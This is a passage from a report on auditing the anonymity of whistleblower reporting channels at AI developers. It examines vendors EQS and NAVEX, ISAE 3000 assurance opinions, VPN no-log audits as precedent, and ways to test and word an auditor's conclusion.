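EQS also protects Integrity Line with a web application firewall, which inspects what visitors send and blocks anything that looks like an attack. This is consistent with the claim about zero tracking, because a firewall can inspect a request without storing it. The claim may also be true only of the platform, which can discard IP addresses even if the equipment in front of it keeps them. The auditor therefore needs to find out what the firewall and the hosting company record about each visitor, and how long they keep it.

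Researchers at an AI developer are more likely than most employees to set off such a firewall. The attacks EQS Group says it blocks include SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. A safety report that quotes a few lines of code or an error message could look similar. Many firewalls log the requests they block even if they log nothing else, and the entry may include the visitor's IP address and part of the text. The auditor should therefore include some harmless code in one of the test reports, with the vendor's agreement.

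EQS Group's *List of Subcontractors* helps identify who might hold such records. Amazon Web Services hosts Integrity Line by default, but customers can choose Telekom, Swisscom or OVH instead. The list names no separate firewall provider for Integrity Line, so EQS or the hosting company may run the firewall. For a different EQS product, the Compliance & Ethics Portal, the list names Cloudflare as a protection service and shows where Cloudflare stores its logs. The auditor should ask for the same information about Integrity Line.

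The list also includes Mailjet for e-mail, several call centres, and Pendo, which provides analytics and collects user feedback. Pendo may run only on the pages that case managers see. The auditor can check by capturing the reporting form's traffic and looking for requests to Pendo.

EQS also says that encryption prevents it from ever reading customers' data. But its platform can use AI to translate reports, rate their severity and route them to an investigator, and EQS lists Microsoft and Amazon as subcontractors for AI services. Software generally needs readable text to do these things. EQS might mean that none of its employees can read a report, even though software processes it. The auditor should ask where the platform decrypts the text, who controls the keys and whether the AI services keep what they receive.

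EQS makes daily backups and stores them for several years, so any IP addresses that the platform recorded by mistake could outlast the investigation.

### NAVEX

AIWI named NAVEX as Anthropic's vendor in December 2025, but Anthropic has since revised its policy, so an auditor would first confirm which vendor the company uses now. If it is still NAVEX, the auditor also needs to know which product Anthropic uses, because NAVEX sells more than one reporting system and its published statements about IP addresses are about one of them, EthicsPoint.

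NAVEX commits to having an annual SOC 2 Type II report "or equivalent" that includes privacy controls. That is a better starting point than the three categories in OneTrust's report, but the auditor still has to read the report to see whether it covers the right product and includes any tests that concern reporters. NAVEX says its ISO 27001 certification is for its primary data centres. That certification may not cover support staff who connect from elsewhere, and one of the companies NAVEX lists as possible support providers is in Bangalore.

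NAVEX's customers publish its assurances on their own reporting pages. Salesforce's *About EthicsPoint* answers an employee who asks whether the log generated by a company computer would identify them. It says that NAVEX keeps no "internal connection logs with IP addresses", so nothing links the employee's PC to EthicsPoint. But the employee asked about the employer's log, which would exist whatever NAVEX did. The word "internal" also leaves open whether a hosting company or firewall provider keeps logs. The page's next paragraph gives better advice, offering people who feel uncomfortable the option of using a computer outside work.

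Another customer's page, NAVEX's *Frequently Asked Questions*, has almost the same text but adds that EthicsPoint is "contractually committed not to pursue a reporter's identity". Salesforce's page lacks that sentence. Salesforce's contract may still contain the commitment, but an auditor shouldn't assume that every customer's does. The commitment stops the vendor from investigating who the reporter is, but not necessarily from handing over a telephone number that the customer asks for.

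Outsiders ask NAVEX for data too. Its *Data Privacy Transparency Report* counts eight requests from government bodies between 2010 and November 2021, and 63 from private parties, typically in civil lawsuits. No later edition seems to be public, although NAVEX describes the report as annual. The figures don't show how many requests concerned hotline reports or how often NAVEX complied.

The report lists data that NAVEX may have to disclose, including telephone numbers, e-mail addresses, login credentials and how a reporter learned about the suspected violation. The list doesn't include IP addresses, but NAVEX doesn't present it as complete. An anonymous reporter's account of how they learned of the problem could be the most revealing item, and the vendor can't delete it without damaging their report.

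These counts leave out the developer's own requests to its vendor, which don't need a court order and should worry a reporter most. NAVEX tells customers that they own their data in its systems and that it processes the data according to their instructions. Such terms are normal, and European law requires something similar, but they give the developer a strong claim to anything the vendor stores about a reporter. The safest vendor therefore stores no identifiers. If a vendor has to store some, such as call records, the contract should prevent the developer from getting them.

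### What else to ask the vendor for

Certificates and policies can't fill these gaps, so the auditor needs evidence from the vendor's systems and contracts.

| Evidence | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Log settings for the firewall, load balancer, web server and hosting account | Which fields each one stores, and when it deletes them |
| Log extracts for the auditor's test reports | Any entry with the volunteer's IP address, device details or telephone number |
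| Contracts with subcontractors | What each may record, how long it may keep it and who can ask for it |
| List of support staff with access, and their recent sessions | Whether anyone can see connection data, and whether customers can request a search |
| The developer's signed contract, with amendments | Whether it lets the developer obtain identifiers |
| Past requests from the developer for data about reporters | What it asked for, and what the vendor replied |

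The log extracts are the most valuable item because they show what the vendor actually recorded, not just what its settings were supposed to record. The auditor gives the vendor the volunteer's IP address and the time of the test report. The vendor searches every log for that address and returns only the matching lines, so the auditor doesn't see data about other customers' reporters. To confirm that the search works, the volunteer also makes a failed login attempt on the case managers' page, which the vendor almost certainly logs. If the extract shows the failed login but no visit to the reporting form, it is real evidence for the vendor's claim about IP addresses. If a visit to the form does appear, the auditor can repeat the search after the stated deletion date to check whether the entry is gone.

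Auditors need to ask separately about telephone reports. NAVEX's list of subcontractors omits suppliers that only route information, such as telecommunications carriers. A carrier may hold the caller's number and the time and length of the call, so an auditor who relied on the list could miss the company with the best record of who called the hotline.

The auditor should read the contract the developer signed, because the vendor's current terms may differ. NAVEX's website has its *Data Processing Addendum (Version 5)* (2023) and links to the previous four versions, and a long-standing customer could be on any of them. The auditor should look for a clause like this: "The vendor will not give the customer any data that could identify an anonymous reporter, including IP addresses, telephone numbers and voice recordings, even if the customer requests it." The clause should also cover the developer's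 lawyers and affiliated companies, and require the vendor to record every request it refuses.

To stop anyone from quietly dropping the clause during an investigation, the contract could require that the developer's board approve any change and that staff be told in advance. It would still need an exception for court orders, which is another reason to prefer deletion.

Vendors may object that these requests go beyond what they normally provide. The developer, as the customer, is in a better position to insist than an outside auditor. SCOPE Europe notes that EQS has documented procedures for audits that customers request, and that the two sides agree on the cost. OpenAI could therefore ask EQS to send the log extracts directly to the auditor. If the vendor refuses, the auditor should assume that the logs contain IP addresses and check whether the contract would let the developer get them.

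## What opinion could an auditor sign, and on what evidence?

ISAE 3000, the standard that PwC used for Integrity Line, would also let an auditor give an opinion on a developer's whole reporting channel. No AI developer seems to have published such an opinion. The closest precedents are opinions on VPN providers that promise to keep no record of what their customers do online.

### How an assurance engagement works

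Under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a company usually measures itself against criteria and reports the result in a written statement, which the auditor checks. A developer might state that its web form stored no reporter's IP address between January and June. The auditor can also measure the company directly, which suits a tracing test because the developer may never have tried one.

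Before accepting the work, the auditor has to judge whether the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to readers. A criterion that counted every report with an empty name field as anonymous would be incomplete, because it would ignore network logs. The auditor must also expect to get enough evidence to support the conclusion.

The two sides then agree on the level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, as in "In our opinion, the form stored no IP addresses." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk and writes "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that the form stored IP addresses." The auditor must also explain that this gives substantially less assurance.

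An auditor giving reasonable assurance can't just ask staff whether a safeguard exists. If the conclusion depends on the safeguard working, the auditor must also test its operating effectiveness. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor may rely more on interviews. That is a particular weakness here because the people interviewed may be the ones reporters fear.

Management also has to sign a letter confirming that it has given the auditor all the relevant information it knows of. For a reporting channel, the letter should state that the developer has disclosed every system that records visits to the form. A dishonest manager could still sign it, but would then have told a specific lie in writing.

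An accounting firm that relies on security testers must assess their competence and objectivity, and it remains fully responsible for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) amendments on using outside experts apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

American accountants follow the AICPA's attestation standards, under which a reasonable-assurance engagement is an examination and a limited-assurance engagement is a review. The company makes its claim in a signed assertion. For example, IBM's auditor examined management's assertion that the company's controls were effective throughout a period. The auditor of Regnology, a software company, checked a written assertion for a period that began on 1 January 2025.

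### When the auditor can't give a clean opinion

A qualified opinion is favourable "except for" a problem that the auditor can confine to part of the subject. Suppose the vendor hands over its web logs but the telephone company refuses to provide call records. If the telephone line is only a small part of the channel, the auditor could give an opinion on the channel except for the possible effects of the missing records.

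An adverse opinion means that the company's statement is wrong in a way that affects the whole statement. Suppose a developer states that nobody at the company can identify a reporter, whatever device the reporter uses. If the tracing team identifies nearly everyone who used a company laptop or the office Wi-Fi, adding an exception for one route would not be enough to make that statement accurate.

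If the vendor refuses all access to its logs, the auditor may have to withdraw or disclaim, which means declining to give a conclusion. The auditor may assume when planning the work that the logs contain IP addresses, but can't report that assumption as a finding. An auditor who learns of the refusal before accepting the job, and sees no other way to get the evidence, should not accept the job as an assurance engagement.

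An auditor can't disclaim an opinion to avoid reporting a known fault. If the auditor lacks the vendor's logs but has found reporters' names in the developer's firewall, the report must describe both problems. The developer also can't drop the office network from the audit just because it dislikes the early results. The auditor needs a reasonable justification for any change in the terms, and can't disregard evidence already obtained.

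Readers also need to read the statement that a clean, or "unqualified", opinion covers. Suppose a developer openly states that its channel fails to hide people who use office Wi-Fi. If the terms of the engagement require an opinion on the statement itself, the auditor can give a clean one, with a paragraph drawing attention to the failure. An employee who saw only the word "unqualified" would be misled about whether the channel is anonymous.

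### What auditors of VPN providers have checked

A commercial VPN sends a customer's internet traffic through the provider's servers, so websites receive the provider's IP address instead of the customer's. The provider could record all of this traffic, but many providers promise to keep no logs. Like Anthropic's "cannot unmask", this promise is a claim about what a company's own systems don't reveal. The table compares three engagements, using KPMG's *ExpressVPN ISAE (UK) 3000 Type I Independent Reasonable Assurance Report* (2025), an announcement by NordVPN (2026), and Szymczak and Rzepecki's *DuckDuckGo VPN No-Log Policy Audit* (2026).

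| | ExpressVPN | NordVPN | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | KPMG | Deloitte Lithuania | Securitum, a security testing firm |
| Standard | ISAE (UK) 3000, reasonable assurance, Type I | ISAE 3000 (Revised), reasonable assurance | No assurance standard named |
| Date or period | As at 28 February 2025 | 10 November to 12 December 2025 | October 2025 to January 2026, with 12 person-days of work |
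| Conclusion | ExpressVPN described its system fairly and designed its safeguards suitably | NordVPN designed and implemented its systems in line with its no-logs statement | The service complied with the policy "as configured at the time of the audit" |
| Who can read the report | Anyone who accepts KPMG's terms | Customers who log in | Anyone |

Szymczak and Rzepecki split the no-logs policy into nine claims, much as an auditor could split a promise of anonymity into four. They read source code, chose live servers at random and compared servers in different regions, while DuckDuckGo's engineers operated the machines. They marked all nine claims "confirmed", including the claim that changes to logging settings need a second person's approval. But they also found that a broad group had potential write access to the code, and they recommended stricter checks. An auditor working under ISAE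 3000 would have had to decide whether that weakness was serious enough to change the conclusion.

KPMG typically inspected one example of each safeguard, such as the settings of one service on one date. It also checked that a file disappeared when a server rebooted and that the system rejected an unapproved change. KPMG did not test operating effectiveness and gave no opinion on it. Its previous opinion, in the *ISAE (UK) 3000 Type I Independent Reasonable Assurance Report* (2023), described the system as at 12 December 2023. Neither opinion covers the 14 months between their dates.

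Publicity about these audits often leaves out such limits. ExpressVPN (2025) told customers that KPMG had given assurance that its systems "functioned as designed", which sounds like an opinion on how they operated. In KPMG's report, reasonable assurance against logging users' activity is an objective that ExpressVPN set for its own safeguards. Engadget's *ExpressVPN's external auditors confirm no-logs policy as of February* reports it as a KPMG finding. NordVPN calls its audits "concrete proof", although Deloitte assessed design and implementation at one point in time. ExpressVPN has since announced a move towards SOC 2-style assurance, which can test whether safeguards work from day to day.

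The terms in ExpressVPN's *Audit report on our privacy policy (2023)* (2023) direct readers to seek verification elsewhere, rely on the document at their own risk and bring no claims against KPMG. Those terms may be tolerable for somebody choosing a VPN, but an employee deciding whether to report a manager has far more to lose.

Critics mostly object to how little the audits cover. *VPNs Aren't A Magic Solution For Privacy*, a guide from the product-testing site RTINGS.com, says customers can't know whether a provider keeps to its practices "after the auditors leave". CyberInsider's *Proton VPN passes no-logs audit that found no user activity retention* (2026) reports that Securitum spent six person-days reviewing Proton VPN in May 2026 and examined only a sample of servers. The previous year's audit excluded Proton's account systems and any formal review of the source code (Securitum, 2025).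 *Proton VPN Free VPN Review* notes that the parent company's privacy policy mentions recording IP addresses for various purposes, some of them vague. A provider can truthfully deny logging on its VPN servers and still hold a customer's IP address in its account system. Similarly, the vendor of a reporting channel can discard IP addresses that the AI developer's firewall keeps.

### When courts and police tested the claims

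PureVPN's policy said it did not "keep any logs", but in 2017 its records helped the FBI link a stalking suspect to two IP addresses, as The Next Web (2017) reported from a court document. The policy listed records PureVPN did not have, such as websites visited and files downloaded, but the list omitted the addresses customers connected from. According to IAPP's *Your VPN could be a privacy trap*, IPVanish advertised a "strict zero-logs policy" and then gave US authorities a customer's name, e-mail address, IP address and connection logs.

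Other providers say they had nothing to hand over. Proton VPN says it could not comply with a 2019 order to produce logs because it had none. At least six Swedish police officers brought a search warrant to Mullvad's office in April 2023, and Mullvad says they left with nothing after staff showed them how the service worked. Private Internet Access received 30 legal requests for data in the last quarter of 2025 and produced no user data, according to CyberInsider's *PIA's no-logs claims backed by new Deloitte audit as govt requests surge*.

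In February 2026 Windscribe said that Dutch authorities had seized one of its servers. The company expected them to find nothing, because the server kept its data only in memory, which is erased when the power goes off. TechRadar's *Dutch authorities seized one of Windscribe VPN's servers* (2026) quotes Citizen Lab researcher John Scott-Railton, who warned that investigators can seize a server without cutting its power. Dutch police had not confirmed the seizure when CyberInsider published *Windscribe alleges warrantless seizure of VPN server by Dutch authorities*.

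The PureVPN and IPVanish cases show that a single disclosure can refute a no-logs claim. Cases in which police got nothing are weaker evidence, because they concern particular customers or servers and the accounts come mainly from the companies themselves. A reporting channel is unlikely to have even that much evidence, because a developer can search its own logs for a reporter's name without a court order, so a failure may never become public.

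### Why a reporting channel is harder to certify

VPN providers sell privacy and may lose customers if they break their promise, but a developer can have a strong motive to identify a reporter. A reporting channel's records are also more scattered. A VPN auditor can concentrate on the provider's servers, while an auditor of a reporting channel has to cover the vendor, the developer's network and any investigators' files.

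Crowds protect VPN customers as well. ExpressVPN stores some data, such as the date of a connection, the location chosen and the amount of data transferred. In the company's example, a customer called John connected to New York on a Tuesday and transferred 823 megabytes. ExpressVPN argues that nobody could tie John to particular online activity because thousands of others used the same location that day. Szymczak and Rzepecki used similar reasoning when they judged that the risk of someone linking a cached domain name to a DuckDuckGo user was negligible. But if only one employee visits a reporting form on a Tuesday, the date alone may be enough to identify them.

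A VPN can also discard traffic after passing it on, but a reporting channel has to keep the report, let people read it and carry replies for months. Even perfect evidence that the vendor stores no IP addresses would not show whether a colleague could recognise the reporter from what they wrote.

### What evidence would support each part of the claim?

The first four rows of the table cover the statements that make up a promise of anonymity. The last row covers a promise about conduct, such as OpenAI's promise to respect a request for anonymity. The middle columns apply to an auditor who wants reasonable assurance, except on reconstruction, where limited assurance is more realistic.

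| Part of the claim | Weakest acceptable evidence | Stronger evidence | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The channel collects no identifier | Settings for every system on the route, opened in front of the auditor, and their change history | Captured traffic and log extracts for test reports on each route | A volunteer's name or IP address in any of the logs |
| It keeps no identifier beyond a stated time | Deletion settings and a search for the oldest entry | Searches for a known visit before and after expiry, and in a restored backup | An entry that outlives its deletion date |
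| Nobody in the listed roles can read an identifier | Account lists taken from each system, compared with the roles | Failed attempts by people in those roles, plus access logs for the whole period | One account that can open the record |
| Nobody in those roles can reconstruct an identifier | A list showing who can obtain each pair of records | A tracing test in which the team pools its records | A correct name that the records support |
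| The company doesn't try to identify reporters | Search histories and requests to Security for the whole period | The same, plus private accounts from past reporters | An instruction, search or prompt aimed at finding a reporter |

Some kinds of evidence deserve more weight than others. From strongest to weakest, a sensible ranking for the claim that nobody can identify a reporter is:

1. **Tracing tests.** The team attempts exactly what the company says is impossible, and may combine records that nobody thought to list.
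2. **Re-performance.** The auditor carries out a safeguard and watches the result, for example by deleting a test report and then searching for it.
3. **Logs.** They show what happened on days when no auditor was there, but they can be incomplete, and administrators may be able to edit them.
4. **Configuration.** Settings show what a system should do now. Somebody may have changed them last week, or another device may keep the same data.
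5. **Interviews.** Staff can reveal a forgotten spreadsheet or an informal habit, but they can also be mistaken or have something to hide.
6. **Policy text.** It tells the auditor what to test. PureVPN's policy shows how little it proves.

This ranking of evidence holds best when the evidence shows that the channel is not anonymous. One well-supported identification of a reporter outweighs any number of correct settings. A tracing team's failure to identify anyone proves much less, so an auditor would base a clean opinion mainly on configuration, logs and re-performance across every route. Auditors should hold interviews early, even though they rank low as evidence, because they help identify the systems to check.

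### Two model opinions

Here is an opinion that no auditor should sign:

> In our opinion, Example AI's reporting channel is anonymous.

The next version is a proposal that no accounting firm has approved. A full assurance report would need other elements, such as a statement about the firm's independence.

> This opinion covers reports that staff sent through Example AI's web form between 1 January and 30 June 2027, from a personal device on an outside connection and with the name field empty. Appendix A contains the criteria. We obtained reasonable assurance about stored data. In our opinion, in all material respects, the systems listed in Appendix B stored no IP address, login, device identifier or file author name for the people who sent these reports. We obtained limited assurance about tracing, using the procedures described in Appendix C, which were less extensive than those for reasonable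 assurance and give substantially less assurance. Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that an investigator, case manager, IT or security employee, or executive could name the sender of such a report with more than a 10 per cent chance of being right, using any record they could open or obtain on request. We did not consider the content of reports or follow-up messages. We give no opinion on telephone or e-mail reports, company devices or networks, recognition by colleagues, identification by vendor staff, disclosure under a court order, or reports sent after 30 June 2027. Example AI has agreed to stop displaying this opinion by 31 December 2027.

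The longer version replaces "anonymous" with criteria an auditor can check: four kinds of stored data and a limit on successful guesses. Without these criteria, the developer and its staff could interpret the short opinion differently.

The opinion names the observers because they have different access. The auditor leaves out colleagues because no account list can show what they remember from a meeting. The auditor also leaves out vendor staff because, in this example, the vendor supplied log extracts but no list of its own accounts. An auditor with better access could include vendor staff.

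The route a report takes matters just as much. One entry in a firewall log could make the short opinion false for everyone reporting from the office, even if people using their own phones remained anonymous. A developer that wants the opinion to cover its office network would have to pay for evidence about that network and accept the result.

The longer opinion covers only the six months "between 1 January and 30 June", whereas "is anonymous" has no end date. To support an opinion on those six months, the auditor would need the history of every logging setting, log extracts from several dates and test reports spread over the period. A single visit in June would support only an opinion about that day.

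Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can reach separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, at different levels of assurance. The auditor could give reasonable assurance about IP addresses, because a known set of systems can be searched for them, but only limited assurance about combining records, because no auditor can try every combination. Five test reports on this route, as in the 40-volunteer design, would be far too few on their own to establish the 10 per cent limit.

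The most uncomfortable exclusion from the opinion is report content, because the details in a report may be the easiest way to identify its writer. But if the auditor didn't state the exclusion, readers could assume that content had been tested. A developer could commission a content test and publish the findings separately, but they would apply only to the volunteers' reports, and the next real report might contain a detail that only two people knew.

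The phrase "in all material respects" also needs a definition. An error of a few dollars rarely matters in a financial audit, but one name stored by a reporting channel could get someone fired, so even a single stored identifier should count as material under the criteria in Appendix A.

The auditor should address the opinion to the staff as well as the board. If the accounting firm insists on terms like KPMG's, which disclaim responsibility to readers, the developer should tell employees so alongside the opinion. The developer may have trouble finding a firm that will accept other terms.

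### Does a clean result prove anything?

A search that finds no identifiers may only show that the auditor looked in the wrong place. Software audits can also miss serious faults, even when repeated. *OpenVPN 2.7 security audit*, by Heuse, describes 18 problems his team found in test versions of a widely used VPN program. One was a critical error that let attackers disrupt a server. It had been in a single line of code since May 2022, despite earlier audits and continuous automated testing. The error was unrelated to logging.

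Appendix C should therefore report both what each search found and what it could detect, including whether the tracing team identified the volunteer whose laptop had ordinary logging switched on.

None of this reveals a log that the developer deliberately hides. KPMG warned ExpressVPN's customers that safeguards can't guarantee protection against collusion, especially among people in positions of authority. At an AI developer, the people in authority may be the ones trying to identify the reporter.

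### What if someone switches on logging the next day?

ISAE 3000 doesn't require auditors to keep testing after they sign. If they later learn of a fact that might have changed the report, they must respond, but they don't have to look for such facts. Other arrangements have to protect the channel's users after the audit.

One safeguard is an alert that goes off when anyone changes a logging setting. Proton VPN asked Securitum to check whether an unauthorised switch from "log=false" to "log=true" would trigger an automatic alarm. ExpressVPN's system runs automated tests on proposed code changes and blocks those that enable logging. A developer could set up similar alerts for the reporting form, covering its own laptops, DNS servers, proxies and firewalls as well as the vendor's platform. The alerts should go to someone outside the teams that control those systems, such as the auditor or a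 board member. To test them, the auditor could ask an administrator to switch on logging for the test copy of the form and check who receives the alert.

Alerts cover only listed settings, so new monitoring software on company laptops could record visits to the form without triggering one. The auditor should ask the company to disclose new monitoring tools before it installs them, and unannounced tests can help catch any that the company fails to mention.

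Soltes proposes a similar check for hotlines in general. He suggests that the FBI call a company's hotline before prosecutors decide on charges, so that the prosecutors don't have to rely on the company's own evidence. To test anonymity, the auditor would send a marked test report on a date that the developer's staff don't know, then ask for the matching logs. The board and vendor would agree to the programme in advance, but not to the dates.

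Surprise tests are better at catching lasting changes than short ones. If someone switches on logging for d days of the year and the auditor tests on k randomly chosen days, the chance that at least one test falls in that time is:

1 − (1 − d/365)<sup>k</sup>

| Logging switched on for | 4 tests a year | 12 tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% | 3% |
| 30 days | 29% | 64% |
| 90 days | 68% | 97% |

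Even monthly tests would almost certainly miss someone who switched on logging for one day to identify one reporter. The auditor might still find the change in the settings history if whoever made it couldn't erase the record.

An expiry date limits how long staff rely on old evidence. The six months in the model opinion is a judgement, not a rule. The developer should take the opinion down sooner if it changes vendor, installs new monitoring tools or moves the form to another network. But expiry helps only people who have not yet reported. If records that could expose an earlier reporter still exist, that person can do nothing if someone new is later able to search them.

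### Could a clean opinion put reporters at risk?

An employee who would have posted an unsigned letter might use the web form because an accounting firm had approved it, and then do so from a work laptop. An honest opinion in an appendix wouldn't prevent that. The warning has to appear before the employee opens the form, in words like these:

> Use your own phone on mobile data, not a work laptop or office Wi-Fi. Auditors checked this route from January to June 2027. They did not check whether people could recognise you from what you write. Leave out details that only you know, unless investigators need them.

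The auditor can show the warning to a few employees and ask which device they would use and what could still identify them. If most answer incorrectly, the developer should rewrite the warning. The audit contract should also bar the developer from advertising the channel as "certified anonymous" or quoting the conclusion without the routes and exclusions.

Employees already see unqualified promises of anonymity and some will believe them, so the danger remains even if an auditor refuses to certify the channel. They could at least learn from a narrow opinion which route someone has checked. But plain warnings may deter people whose reports the company needs. No published study seems to have measured whether an audit opinion leads staff to take more care or less.

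Publishing an adverse opinion that names the log in which reporters' visits appear would warn staff, but it would also show a hostile manager where to look. The auditor could tell the board first, so that it can lock the log and delete the entries if the law allows, while the developer immediately warns staff not to use the logged route. That warning would come too late for people who have already used it, and the auditor may be unable to reach them all without looking up who they are.
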